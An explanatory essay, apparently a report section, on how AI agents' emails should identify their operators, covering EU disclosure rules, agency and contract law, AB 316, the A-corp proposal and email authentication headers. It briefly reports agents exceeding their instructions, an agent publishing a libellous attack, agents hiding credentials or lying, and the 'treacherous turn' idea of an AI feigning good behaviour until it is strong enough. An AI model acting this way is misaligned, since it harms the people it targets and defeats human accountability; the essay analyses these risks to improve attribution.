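A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If the notice was missing, Hale could complain to a national market surveillance authority, but her complaint would concern Quillhost's design of the agent and would not necessarily stop Eastmere from writing to her again.

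#### Older EU duties to name the sender

Even if a court rejected the second half of paragraph 31, Eastmere would probably still have to identify itself to Hale. Under Article 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation that gets someone's personal data from a source other than that person must tell them who it is and how to contact it. If it uses the data to write to them, it must give them this information by the first message. Eastmere's agent found Hale on a woodworkers' guild's web page, so the duty would normally apply. Exceptions include one for people acting in a purely personal capacity.

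The EU's ePrivacy Directive also prohibits direct marketing emails that conceal the identity of the sender "on whose behalf the communication is made". This wording is very close to that of paragraph 31, but the directive's rule is binding once member states have put it into national law. The guidelines confirm that Article 50(1) does not affect data protection duties.

In the EU, then, Hale could be entitled to both pieces of information without relying on paragraph 31. Quillhost would be responsible for the notice that she is dealing with an AI, and Eastmere for identifying itself. This division suits what each of them controls. But because the duties are separate, Quillhost could comply with Article 50(1) even if the email Hale received failed to identify the charity.

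### The four signatures under these laws

California's bot law and CAN-SPAM probably wouldn't affect Eastmere's actual email, so all four signatures would be lawful under both. The table uses three stricter tests and also shows what CAN-SPAM would require if this were a sales email. It assumes that the wording appears at the top of the message and in the From line, and that any sales email includes a postal address and a way to opt out.

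| Signature | AB 410, if it had passed | CAN-SPAM, for a sales email | Article 50(1) | Paragraph 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osier, an AI model from Osier Labs | Passes | Probably fails | Probably passes | Fails, because it omits the charity |
| Eastmere Tool Library | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails, because it omits the AI |
| Nora Bell | Fails | Probably fails | Fails | Fails on both counts |
| Nora, an AI agent run by Eastmere Tool Library | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

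None of the four would fully satisfy the GDPR, because none includes contact details. If Eastmere put the combined signature in the first line and added its postal address and a way to refuse further mail, it would meet all these requirements, except that the GDPR requires some further privacy information. Eastmere would probably get fewer replies with the AI notice, judging by the disclosure experiments. If Hale lived in California, Eastmere could lawfully leave the notice out.

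## Who answers in law for what an agent sends

The name on an agent's message affects whom the recipient can find more than it affects who is liable. Liability depends mainly on who used the agent, for what purpose and how carefully. The cases where the name does affect liability mostly involve contracts.

Suppose Nora's email promises to refund the $60 Ruth Hale will spend to ship a chest of planes, and Eastmere Tool Library has allowed the agent to make such promises. Hale ships the chest and gets no refund. Assume American law applies and the promise is a binding contract.

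### If Nora were a person

Hale's claim would fall under agency law, the rules on when one person can bind another. American courts often follow the Restatement, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Eastmere would be the principal here.

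Sections 6.01 to 6.03 of the full Restatement sort contracts by what the other side knows. If Hale knows that Nora is acting for Eastmere, the principal is "disclosed". If she knows that Nora is acting for somebody but not for whom, the principal is "unidentified". If she thinks Nora is acting for herself, the principal is "undisclosed".

| Principal | Example of a signature | Who owes Hale $60 if Nora is a person? | Who owes it if Nora is software? |
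|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Nora, for Eastmere Tool Library | Eastmere | Eastmere |
| Unidentified | Nora, for a local charity | Eastmere and Nora | Eastmere |
| Undisclosed | Nora Bell | Eastmere and Nora | Eastmere |

These are the usual results, but the parties can agree otherwise. Eastmere owes the money in every row, and Hale can also claim from Nora in only some of them. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) explains that an agent who hides the principal is liable because the other side thought it was contracting with the agent. The rule also gives human agents a good reason to name their principals, since that is the easiest way to avoid paying the principals' debts.

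### Where agency law fails for software

The Restatement's definition of agency requires two persons who both consent to the relationship. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot consent, own money or be a party to a contract. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

In the last column of the table, Hale is therefore worst off when she knows least about whom she is dealing with. A human Nora Bell would owe her the $60 personally, so Hale could claim it from the one person she had heard of. If Nora is software, only Eastmere owes the money, and the email doesn't mention Eastmere. A human agent also has an incentive to name the principal, to avoid being personally liable, but this incentive disappears with software because software can't owe debts.

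A second gap appears when the complaint is about a wrong such as libel rather than a broken promise. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. An agent like MJ Rathbun is not an employee, so someone it defames may have to show that the operator was personally at fault, or persuade a court to extend the employment rule to software.

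### Rules that attribute a message to a person

Legislatures have largely closed the first gap for contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is law in every US state except New York, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Proskauer. Under UETA, a program that can act without human review is an "electronic agent." In their comments, the drafters call such a program a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

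Under Section 14, as enacted by the West Virginia Legislature in *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Eastmere could not avoid paying Hale merely because none of its staff had read the promise.

Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a person if the message was that person's act. The drafters give three examples that they treat alike: a buyer types their own name on an emailed purchase order, an authorized employee types it for them, and the buyer's computer detects low stock and issues an order with the buyer's name on it. The drafters add that the rule prevents anyone from attributing the computer's order to the machine.

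A name is common evidence of whose act a message was, but the law doesn't require one. Section 9 allows proof "in any manner", and the comments mention fax headers, letterheads, numerical codes and cryptographic keys. If Quillhost's records showed that Eastmere had set the task, Hale could use them to hold Eastmere to an email signed "Nora Bell". But she would first have to learn that Quillhost existed and get the records.

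UETA's drafters assumed that programs would stay within their preset instructions. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might change this during the life of the statute and left it to courts to adapt. The statute covers only business, commercial and governmental dealings between two or more persons. The thank-you email an agent sent to Rob Pike falls outside it, and a gift of old tools to a charity might too.

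One of UETA's protections depends on being able to reach the person behind the agent. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent can undo the result if the program offered no chance to correct it. To cancel, a customer who mistakenly orders 20 research briefs from an iLands agent instead of two must promptly notify "the other person", return or destroy the briefs as that person reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from them. A reply to the agent's mailbox may well count as notice, but a customer who knows only the agent's first name will find it harder to enforce the cancellation if the agent ignores the notice.

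#### The 2024 Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes for states to adopt. In July 2024 it approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it later published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has force only in countries that enact it.

Article 7 first lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard business terms that build on the Model Law in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. A stranger like Hale has no such agreement, so the fallback rule would apply to her. That rule attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

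The guide reads this as the person with the strongest link to the action, and lists factors that may help to identify them:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself
- who benefited from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade customs and the parties' established practices

The list does not include the name on the message, although a court could still consider it among the circumstances. Eastmere deployed Nora, set the task and would receive the tools, so the refund promise would be Eastmere's under any of the four signatures. The iLands emails are harder to attribute. If an agent chose its own customers and product, the factors could point either to the user or to iLands, which designed the token system and may have benefited from the sales.

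An unexpected result doesn't prevent attribution. But under an optional article, the other side can't rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the attributed party could not reasonably have expected it. If Nora had promised Hale $60,000 for shipping, Hale could hardly insist on it whatever the signature, but the signature might matter if she had promised $600. A recipient who knows that software wrote the offer has more reason to suspect an error than one who thinks a Ms Bell considered it. An AI notice could therefore give the operator a way out of a bad bargain, though no court has to read the article this way.

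UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Attribution identifies the person behind the output, and other law determines whether that person has to pay. If Nora's email had contained a false statement instead of a promise, these rules would attribute it to Eastmere, but Hale would still need a legal ground for claiming compensation.

### Blaming the machine

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns what a chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare, applied for the reduced fare within days and was refused.

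Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". (Some later accounts attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is the tribunal's.) The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are commonly responsible for what their representatives tell customers.

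Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. That meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care and had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling supports the view that a company can't avoid liability by blaming its software, but it applies only partly to unsolicited email. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts. The duty of care came from the relationship between an airline and its customer, and Hale has no such relationship with Eastmere. Moffatt also knew whose chatbot it was, because it was on Air Canada's website. Someone who gets an email from "Nora Bell" at a platform's domain can't tell from the address whose agent sent it.

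#### California's AB 316

California has since put a similar principle into statute. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text.

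The bill was largely a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence when it analysed an earlier version of the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), and it cited Moffatt's case as an attempt to use it. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would use the bill to exclude any evidence about how an AI had behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final text expressly lets defendants present evidence on all three.

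If Scott Shambaugh sued MJ Rathbun's operator for libel in California, AB 316 would bar the operator from using the defense that the agent had acted alone. The operator could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, and Shambaugh would have to prove every element of libel, including a false statement of fact and some degree of fault.

Fault is difficult to judge when no person wrote the words. UNCITRAL's guide describes the same difficulty in contract law, where a party's intentions or knowledge can matter. Its drafters considered a rule for determining a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the question to judges. A court that took this approach with MJ Rathbun might look at the operator's instructions, few words of supervision and actions after learning of the post.

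In the invented example, Osier Labs developed the AI, Quillhost may have modified it and Eastmere used it. AB 316 would prevent all three from blaming Nora, but not from blaming one another. They could also try to blame the victim, as some jurors did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. The statute does not divide responsibility among the remaining parties, and none of its provisions depends on which name the message carried.

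### What the operator's name adds

An operator's name can matter legally when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose Eastmere had told Nora never to promise money, and Nora promised Hale the $60 anyway. Nora would have had no actual authority to do so. But under the Restatement's rule on "apparent authority", a principal is bound if the other side reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal did or said.

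If Eastmere gave the agent a mailbox at Eastmere's domain and put Eastmere's name in the signature, Hale's belief would be traceable to Eastmere. A charity might also plausibly offer a modest refund for shipping. The rule covers "an agent or other actor", so a court might apply it to software directly. The court might instead treat the email as Eastmere's own statement, which would give Hale the same $60.

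If a swindler's agent signed itself "Eastmere Tool Library", Eastmere would normally owe Hale nothing, because her belief that the agent acted for the charity would come from the swindler. That could change if Eastmere learned that people were being deceived and did nothing. The American Law Institute also sets out a rule of estoppel, which can make a person liable for a transaction that others wrongly believe was made on that person's behalf. The rule applies if the person caused the belief, intentionally or carelessly, or knew that others might act on it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. A charity that discovers such emails would therefore be wise to post a warning.

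Leaving its name off the email would not protect Eastmere from a promise it had forbidden its agent to make. Under section 2.06 of the Restatement, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on private instructions that give an agent less authority than the other side would reasonably have expected if it had known about the principal. If a court extended this rule to software, and Hale managed to find out that Eastmere was behind the email from "Nora Bell", she could still claim her $60.

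### What the vendor's name adds

A vendor's name on a message doesn't make the vendor liable for it. If Eastmere's agent signs as "Osier, an AI model from Osier Labs" without permission, Osier Labs has made no promise to Hale and may have a complaint against Eastmere.

In the United States, the federal trademark statute, the Lanham Act, allows claims for false endorsement. These claims apply when someone uses a name in connection with goods or services in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether the name's owner is affiliated with those goods or services or has approved them. Only a business whose commercial interests have suffered can bring the claim, so a misled recipient could not. People may still generally use a trademark to refer truthfully to the owner's product if they don't suggest sponsorship.

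The exact words therefore matter. "Written with Osier for Eastmere Tool Library" accurately describes Osier as a tool and would be hard to challenge. "Osier Labs" alone in the display name is much riskier, since recipients could easily take the company for the sender. The name "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" on AI Village's email to Pike was in between, since it correctly identified the software but misled some readers about the sender. The email also wasn't a sales message, so a court might doubt that the statute applied.

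If a product inserts its vendor's name, as Claude Code does by default in commit messages, the vendor can hardly say it never permitted that use. But few readers would reasonably take "Generated with Claude Code" to mean that Anthropic guarantees the code or will honour the developer's promises.

Estoppel could create an obligation where the name alone does not. If Osier Labs learned that people were giving away tools because they thought the emails came from an Osier Labs charity drive, it would have a legal reason to correct them. The rule applies only if someone has acted to their detriment in a transaction, so readers who were merely angry with Anthropic about Pike's email would have no claim.

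Otherwise, a vendor's liability depends on its conduct. A court would probably ask whether the vendor ran the agent itself, took reasonable care in designing and releasing it, or ignored reports of harm. Anthropic ran the test that produced the false murder tip, so its legal position would have been the same if the message had been signed "a concerned citizen". Similarly, a vendor that releases a carelessly designed agent cannot protect itself by keeping its name off the agent's emails.

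### What an agent's own name adds

The names "Nora" and "MJ Rathbun" don't identify anyone a court can order to pay, but they may still be useful as leads. American courts often let claimants sue an unknown "John Doe" and then seek an order requiring a company, such as a mailbox provider, to hand over account records. Few people would do this for a $60 refund, because it takes money and time, and it fails if the company kept no records or the operator gave false details.

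An operator who uses the agent's name is responsible for the same contracts and wrongs as one who signs openly. But an operator who expects never to be found has little reason to care, so the legal rules are only as effective as the recipient's means of tracing the agent. A disclosure duty such as the one in paragraph 31 of the EU guidelines would make tracing easier by putting the principal's name in the message.

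### Making the agent itself answerable

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that finding the human will not always be enough. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each of an AI's actions to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which separates AI agents from one another by their stable, coherent goals. "Nora, an AI agent run by Eastmere Tool Library" provides thin identity if it is true. The name "Nora" would provide thick identity only if it kept referring to the same goal-directed entity.

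Arbel and colleagues base their case for thick identity on the limits of human control. An operator may be bankrupt or abroad. Even a solvent, careful operator cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does, because people use agents to delegate decisions. Arbel and colleagues compare this with a Walmart employee who commits murder. The employer should sometimes be liable, they argue, but it would be perverse if the law could never punish the employee. They want the law to be able to penalize an AI agent as well, so that an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid unlawful means.

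Such a penalty works only if it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a society that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to treat them as a single agent, or Anna will take the blame while Betty carries on.

These boundaries are hard to draw for AI agents, which can copy themselves, hand work to other models and disappear when a task ends. MJ Rathbun kept its name while its operator switched it between several vendors' models. Whether it was the same agent throughout depends on whether its goals stayed the same through the switches, and an outsider would find that very hard to tell.

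#### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to identify themselves when they set it up. A public registry would list it under a unique identifier, preferably a string of letters and numbers, since ordinary names are easy to confuse.

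The owner would give a managing AI a cryptographic key, and the manager could issue limited credentials to other agents. One agent might be allowed to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or customer could check an agent's credential against the registry before dealing with it. Whatever an agent did with a valid credential would legally be the A-corp's act, and the A-corp could not argue in its defense that a subordinate agent had overstepped its job.

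This arrangement would provide thin identity through the registered owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's property. AIs need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so a manager that could lose the A-corp's assets in a lawsuit would share control only with agents whose goals matched its own. A-corps that shared control with the wrong agents would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave, over time, like single, coherent agents, without anyone having to work out how many AIs each contains.

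If Nora acted through an A-corp, the A-corp would owe Hale her $60 from its own funds. The registered number beside "Nora" would then identify a party Hale could sue. That would give her a second defendant, as agency law does for people who deal with a human agent.

The proposal fits purchases and loans better than unsolicited messages. A bank can refuse to pay until it has checked a credential, but nobody checks one before reading a blog post or an email. An action counts as an A-corp's only if the agent presents the A-corp's credential, so an agent planning an attack like MJ Rathbun's would have good reason to withhold it. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would fail where strangers never chose to deal with an agent, where agents lie, or where the other side prefers not to know. They would eventually require agents that take public-facing actions to register, and businesses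 and platforms to check them. For email, mailbox providers would probably do much of the checking.

#### Objections to the A-corp

One objection is that penalties deter people through fear and loss, which AIs may not feel. Arbel and colleagues reply that deterrence only requires an agent to change its behaviour when the consequences of its options change, and they built an interactive simulation that lets readers test this on language models. The iLands agents, which sought paying work because they needed tokens, give the reply some support. The reply is less convincing for an agent like Tenner, whose task lasted only 24 hours. Damages awarded months later could not affect such a task unless a longer-lived manager had something to lose.

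A-corps could also help a dangerous AI. It might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to pursue harmful goals openly, which AI safety researchers call a "treacherous turn". Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would put them where courts could see and seize them. A lawful way to grow richer would make breaking the law less attractive, and other A-corps that profited from trade would have reason to resist a rogue AI. But the courts would not deter an AI that expected to overpower them, and Arbel and colleagues concede that A-corps cannot solve the alignment problem alone.

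If A-corps succeeded, AIs might come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go somewhere anyway, quite possibly to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This assumes that people would keep enough political power to impose the tax, and part of the worry is that they might not.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime and could move to the most lenient jurisdiction. Arbel and colleagues would control them by controlling access to things that are hard to do without, such as American markets and computing power. Limits on computing power may restrain an A-corp that needs a lot of it, but an agent can send many emails with very little.

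For Hale, the most practical objection is that the A-corp might have almost no money. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose only what they had put into the A-corp. An operator could give one $5 and have it write to thousands of strangers. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and should do so readily with A-corps. They would also drop limited liability if experience showed the need. In either case, Hale would have to sue the owner as well as the A-corp, and she might not know who the owner was. Owners would register their identities, but Arbel and colleagues compare the credential to a credit card, which a shop can verify without learning everything the bank knows about the customer. In ordinary dealings, the owner's name could stay hidden until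 investigators or a court asked for it.

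## What email standards can express and prove about a sender

Hale's mail provider can run several checks on Nora's email before Hale sees it. These checks establish which internet domain authorised the message, but not which model wrote it or who set the task. Other lines in an email can name an agent or its operator, but mostly without proof.

### Author, sender and secretary

Resnick's email format standard allows a message up to three lines about its origin. "From" holds the mailbox of the author, meaning the "person(s) or system(s) responsible for the writing of the message". "Sender" holds the mailbox of whoever transmits it. "Reply-To" lists one or more addresses for replies, which otherwise go to the From address.

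In Resnick's example, a secretary sends a message for somebody else. The secretary's mailbox goes in the Sender field and the other person's goes in the From field. If the author also transmits the message, it should have no Sender field.

An agent could fill either role. If someone at Eastmere Tool Library had dictated the email, Nora would be the secretary, with the charity in From and Nora in Sender. But the staff member only typed a short task, and Nora chose Hale and wrote every word. The standard allows a "system" to be an author, so Nora's own address could go in From. Much depends on whether "responsible", which the standard does not define, means having produced the text, as Nora's software did, or being answerable for it, as only Eastmere can be.

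An earlier standard, RFC 822, defined the Sender field in a way that suits software agents well. Bernstein, who has written mail software, quotes the definition as "the authenticated identity of the AGENT (person, system or process)" that sends the message. Later versions dropped the word "authenticated", and today anyone can put any address in the field.

Hale might never see a Sender line. According to the IETF, the developers of DMARC, the standard for checking a message's visible domain, considered checking Sender too but decided against it, partly because mail programs handle the line inconsistently. If DMARC had checked Sender, a forger could have put an acceptable domain there, where few people would look, and a false one in From. If Eastmere treated Nora as a secretary, Hale would see the charity's name but might not learn that an agent was involved.

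Eastmere could instead list both mailboxes in From, which the standard allows if the message also has a Sender line. But a mail provider may reject such a message without further checks. In the IETF's experience, most messages with several From addresses are abusive or unwanted.

Reply-To is more promising, because it can send Hale's answer to the agent and a person at once:

```
From: Nora <nora@quillhost.example>
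Reply-To: nora@quillhost.example, office@eastmere.example
```

If Hale asked for no more email, someone at the charity could read her request even if Nora ignored it. None of the four signatures makes that possible. But DMARC doesn't check Reply-To either, so a swindler could set it to send her reply to any address.

These rules are stable, though their text is being revised. The IETF's steering group has approved a successor to the 2008 standard with essentially the same rules on these three lines (IESG, *Protocol Action*). *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026) still cited the successor as a draft in August 2026, so the 2008 version remains the published standard.

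### A label for automatic mail

Since 2004 another header, Auto-Submitted, has let software mark its mail as automatic. The value "auto-generated" is for messages that a program starts, "auto-replied" is for automatic answers, and "no" means a person sent the message. The header's main purpose is to prevent loops. A program that sends out-of-office notes should not answer a message marked as automatic, because two such programs could keep answering each other.

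Nobody read Nora's email before it was sent, so "auto-generated" would be a fair label. But the label goes in a hidden header, which Hale would see only if her mail program displayed it, and the header has no place for the operator's name.

The "auto-generated" label is too broad to distinguish agents from other automated senders. A nightly backup report and a begging letter from an iLands agent could both carry it, so a mail program that hid everything with that label might also hide useful notices.

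### Three checks on a domain

SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, checks whether the server delivering a message may send mail for the domain in the message's return address. The domain's owner publishes a list of permitted servers, and the receiving server checks whether the delivering server is on it. The return address is part of the delivery instructions, or "envelope", that one mail server gives another, and it can differ from the address in the From line.

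DKIM, or DomainKeys Identified Mail, checks a cryptographic signature:

1. The sending system computes a short fingerprint of the message's text and of selected header lines.
2. It signs the result with a private key and adds a header that names the signing domain.
3. The receiving system fetches that domain's public key from the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names.
4. It uses the key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the signed parts.

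An email can pass SPF or DKIM and still show a false sender address. A criminal can own a domain, publish a list of servers for it and sign mail with its key. An email could then pass both checks for the criminal's domain while its From line showed Eastmere's domain.

DMARC closes this gap with a test called domain alignment. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version, RFC 9989, which the IETF published in May 2026. The domain in the From line must match a domain that passed either SPF or DKIM. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed alignment requires only that they belong to the same organisation's domain. Under relaxed alignment, a signature by eastmere.example would therefore cover an email from nora@agents.eastmere.example. Herr and Levine report that relaxed alignment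 suits nearly all domain owners.

The domain's owner also publishes a policy for mail that fails DMARC. The owner can express no preference, call the message suspicious or call the use of the domain invalid. The recipient's mail provider decides whether to follow the policy. Without a published policy, a message cannot pass DMARC.

Sharing a platform can weaken these checks. Suppose Eastmere adds Quillhost's servers to its SPF list so that Nora can write from Eastmere's domain. Quillhost's other customers use the same servers, so unless Quillhost prevents it, one of their agents could send mail under Eastmere's address and pass. The IETF warns of "overly permissive" sources like this, and the group that revised DMARC discussed dropping SPF but could not agree. Eastmere would be safer leaving Quillhost off the list and giving it a DKIM key, provided Quillhost used the key only for Eastmere's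 mail.

### What a pass would show about the email to Pike

The thank-you note that Rob Pike received from AI Village had this From line:

```
From: "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" <claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org>
```

Suppose the email to Pike passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC for agentvillage.org. The SPF result would show that an approved server delivered the message. A DKIM signature has to cover the From line, so a valid one would show that nobody had altered the display name after signing. The DMARC result would tie the SPF and DKIM results to the domain Pike could see. Together, the three results would show that the owner of agentvillage.org had authorised this message to use its domain.

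A message from an outsider who forged the address to embarrass AI Village should have failed the test, if AI Village controlled its servers and keys properly.

The checks would not prove the rest of the line. The message would also have passed with "GPT-5.2 Model" or "Anthropic" as the display name. The checks do not validate "claude-opus-4.5" either, because they cover only the domain, not the part before the @ sign, as Herr and Levine explain.

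A pass would also not show that Claude wrote the email. DKIM protects the finished text, whether a model, a person or both composed it. None of the three checks would consult Anthropic's domain, so they could not show whether a claim about the vendor was true. They would not even establish that Sage ran the project, because control of a domain does not reveal its owner's legal name.

A vendor could in principle vouch for a message by adding its own signature, since one email can carry several. But it would have to see the finished email, which a vendor that only hosts the model does not. Herr and Levine also describe a DKIM signature as a way for a domain's owner to claim "some responsibility" for a message. Osier Labs would have little reason to claim responsibility for an email that Eastmere's agent wrote and Quillhost sent.

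A DMARC pass is not evidence that the sender is honest. A scammer could register a lookalike domain such as eastmere-tools.example, set up all three checks correctly and pass every time. Herr and Levine say that DMARC does not address lookalike domains.

The checks therefore help Hale most if she can find out which domain the charity uses. If its established website is at eastmere.example and Nora's email passes the checks for that domain, Hale has evidence that a swindler would struggle to fake. If Nora writes from quillhost.example, a pass identifies the platform but doesn't prove that Eastmere is involved, whatever name appears in the email's signature.

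### A header for the people responsible

In June 2026, two Google employees proposed adding the missing information to the message. *Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026) starts from the view that people should be able to recognise an agent's email and know which humans are responsible for it. In its example, an agent sends unwanted mail and the recipient wants to ask the responsible person to stop it.

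The proposal has two headers, and either one marks a message as the work of an agent. "Agent-of" lists the email addresses of the responsible humans. Nora's email might include:

```
Agent-of: office@eastmere.example
```

If several people control an agent, the header can list them all or give one shared address. When an agent creates another agent, the new one should receive the same details. Passing them on would matter for a team like Gaskell's, where a recipient may hear from an agent that no person set up directly.

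The "Agent-attribution" header is for more complicated arrangements. It holds structured data, encoded as a string that is hard to read without software. The data could describe who delegated what to whom, but the draft does not yet define a vocabulary for it. One platform might label a person "owner" and another "controller", and a mail provider would have no standard way to compare the labels. If a message has both headers, the receiving system should combine the lists of people they identify.

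The headers identify humans rather than vendors. Agent-of has no place for "Osier" or "Osier Labs", so it would not encourage readers to blame a company that only supplied the model. It shows that an agent sent the message and who answers for it. This is similar to the information in paragraph 31 of the EU guidelines, but a hidden header alone would not satisfy the guidelines.

#### When the operator's address does not align

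Without further checks, a spammer could put an enemy's address in the Agent-of header so that angry recipients would blame that person. Chuang and Gustafsson therefore require receiving systems to confirm that a valid DKIM signature covers the headers. Before using a responsible person's address, the receiving system must also check that the address's domain aligns with a signing domain under DMARC's relaxed rule.

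This can exclude honest operators. Suppose Nora writes from Quillhost's domain, Quillhost signs the email, and Jo Marsh, the staff member who set the task, gives a personal webmail address for the Agent-of header. The From address aligns because its domain matches the signature, but the Agent-of address does not because the webmail company has not signed the email. Hale's mail provider could still treat the message as an agent's, but it could not rely on the header to identify Marsh.

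The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that every signature is valid.

| Nora's address | Signing domain | Agent-of address | Does From align? | Does Agent-of align? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nora@quillhost.example | quillhost.example | jo.marsh@webmail.example | Yes | No |
| nora@quillhost.example | quillhost.example | eastmere@quillhost.example | Yes | Yes |
| nora@agents.eastmere.example | eastmere.example | office@eastmere.example | Yes | Yes |
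| nora@quillhost.example | Both quillhost.example and eastmere.example | office@eastmere.example | Yes | Apparently yes |
| nora@eastmere-tools.example, set up by a swindler | eastmere-tools.example | office@eastmere-tools.example | Yes | Yes |

The second arrangement would probably suit a platform with many small customers. Quillhost could give each customer an address at Quillhost's domain and forward the mail. Hale could then reach Marsh without learning Marsh's name or private address. iLands could do the same for its users, which would partly address the concern about naming private individuals. However, the operator's contact address would then depend on the platform being honest and continuing to forward mail.

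In the fourth arrangement, Eastmere lets Quillhost add a signature for Eastmere's domain. DMARC accepts a message if any of its signatures aligns. The draft requires alignment with "a passing" signature, which seems to work the same way, though the draft does not discuss this case.

Alignment checks only domains, so one customer of a webmail company could list another customer as the responsible human and still pass the check. The company would have to prevent this itself, for example by letting customers list only addresses they have shown they control.

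#### Two claims, and no promise that anyone will see them

Chuang and Gustafsson write that the presence of a header is "simply a claim by the sender" that an agent created the email, together with a claim about who is responsible, and that it implies no trustworthiness. Mail providers have to judge for themselves how useful the information is. The swindler in the last row of the table passes every test because the swindler controls the whole domain.

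Hale may not get an answer even if the header is accurate, because the draft does not require anyone to read mail sent to the Agent-of address. A careless operator could direct that mail to a mailbox that only another agent checks.

Tenner, the agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier, could not find a channel for declaring itself. The Agent-of header would provide one for email. But the draft does not ask mail providers to treat declared agents any better than undeclared ones. If providers sent every message with the header to the spam folder, operators would have a reason to leave it off.

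The draft also does not require mail programs to display either header. It calls Agent-of "human readable", meaning that a person could understand it after opening the full headers, but few recipients ever do. Google could show the information to a great many people through Gmail, but the draft contains no commitment to do so. Mail programs already treat Sender unevenly, which suggests they may do the same with these headers.

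The proposal is an early-stage Internet-Draft intended for experimental use. Chuang and Gustafsson submitted it through a channel for independent authors rather than through an IETF working group. Such drafts expire within six months unless their authors renew them. This first version expires on 21 December 2026, and it is not yet known whether they will renew it. Platforms could add an Agent-of line even if the draft lapsed, because the email format allows extra headers, but mail providers would have less reason to look for it.

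### What DKIM2 would add

A planned successor to DKIM would protect these headers better. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a signature that covers nearly every header by default. With the present DKIM, the signing system chooses which headers to cover. If Quillhost left Agent-of out of the signature, someone handling the message later could add a false Agent-of line without breaking it. Under Chuang and Gustafsson's rule, receiving systems should not rely on that line. With DKIM2, they could normally detect that it had been added.

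DKIM2 does not sign headers whose names begin with "X-", a common prefix for headers that platforms invent for their own use. If Quillhost recorded the customer in a header called "X-Agent-Operator", DKIM2 would not protect that header, though it would protect "Agent-of".

DKIM2 would also record each message's route. Every signature would normally include the return address and intended recipient from the envelope, and systems that forwarded the message would generally add their own signatures. This record is meant to counter "replay", in which a spammer takes one signed message and sends copies to thousands of people. Today someone could do this with Nora's email to Hale, and each copy could still carry a valid signature from Quillhost. With DKIM2, a copy sent directly to a stranger would fail verification, because the recorded recipient would still be Hale.

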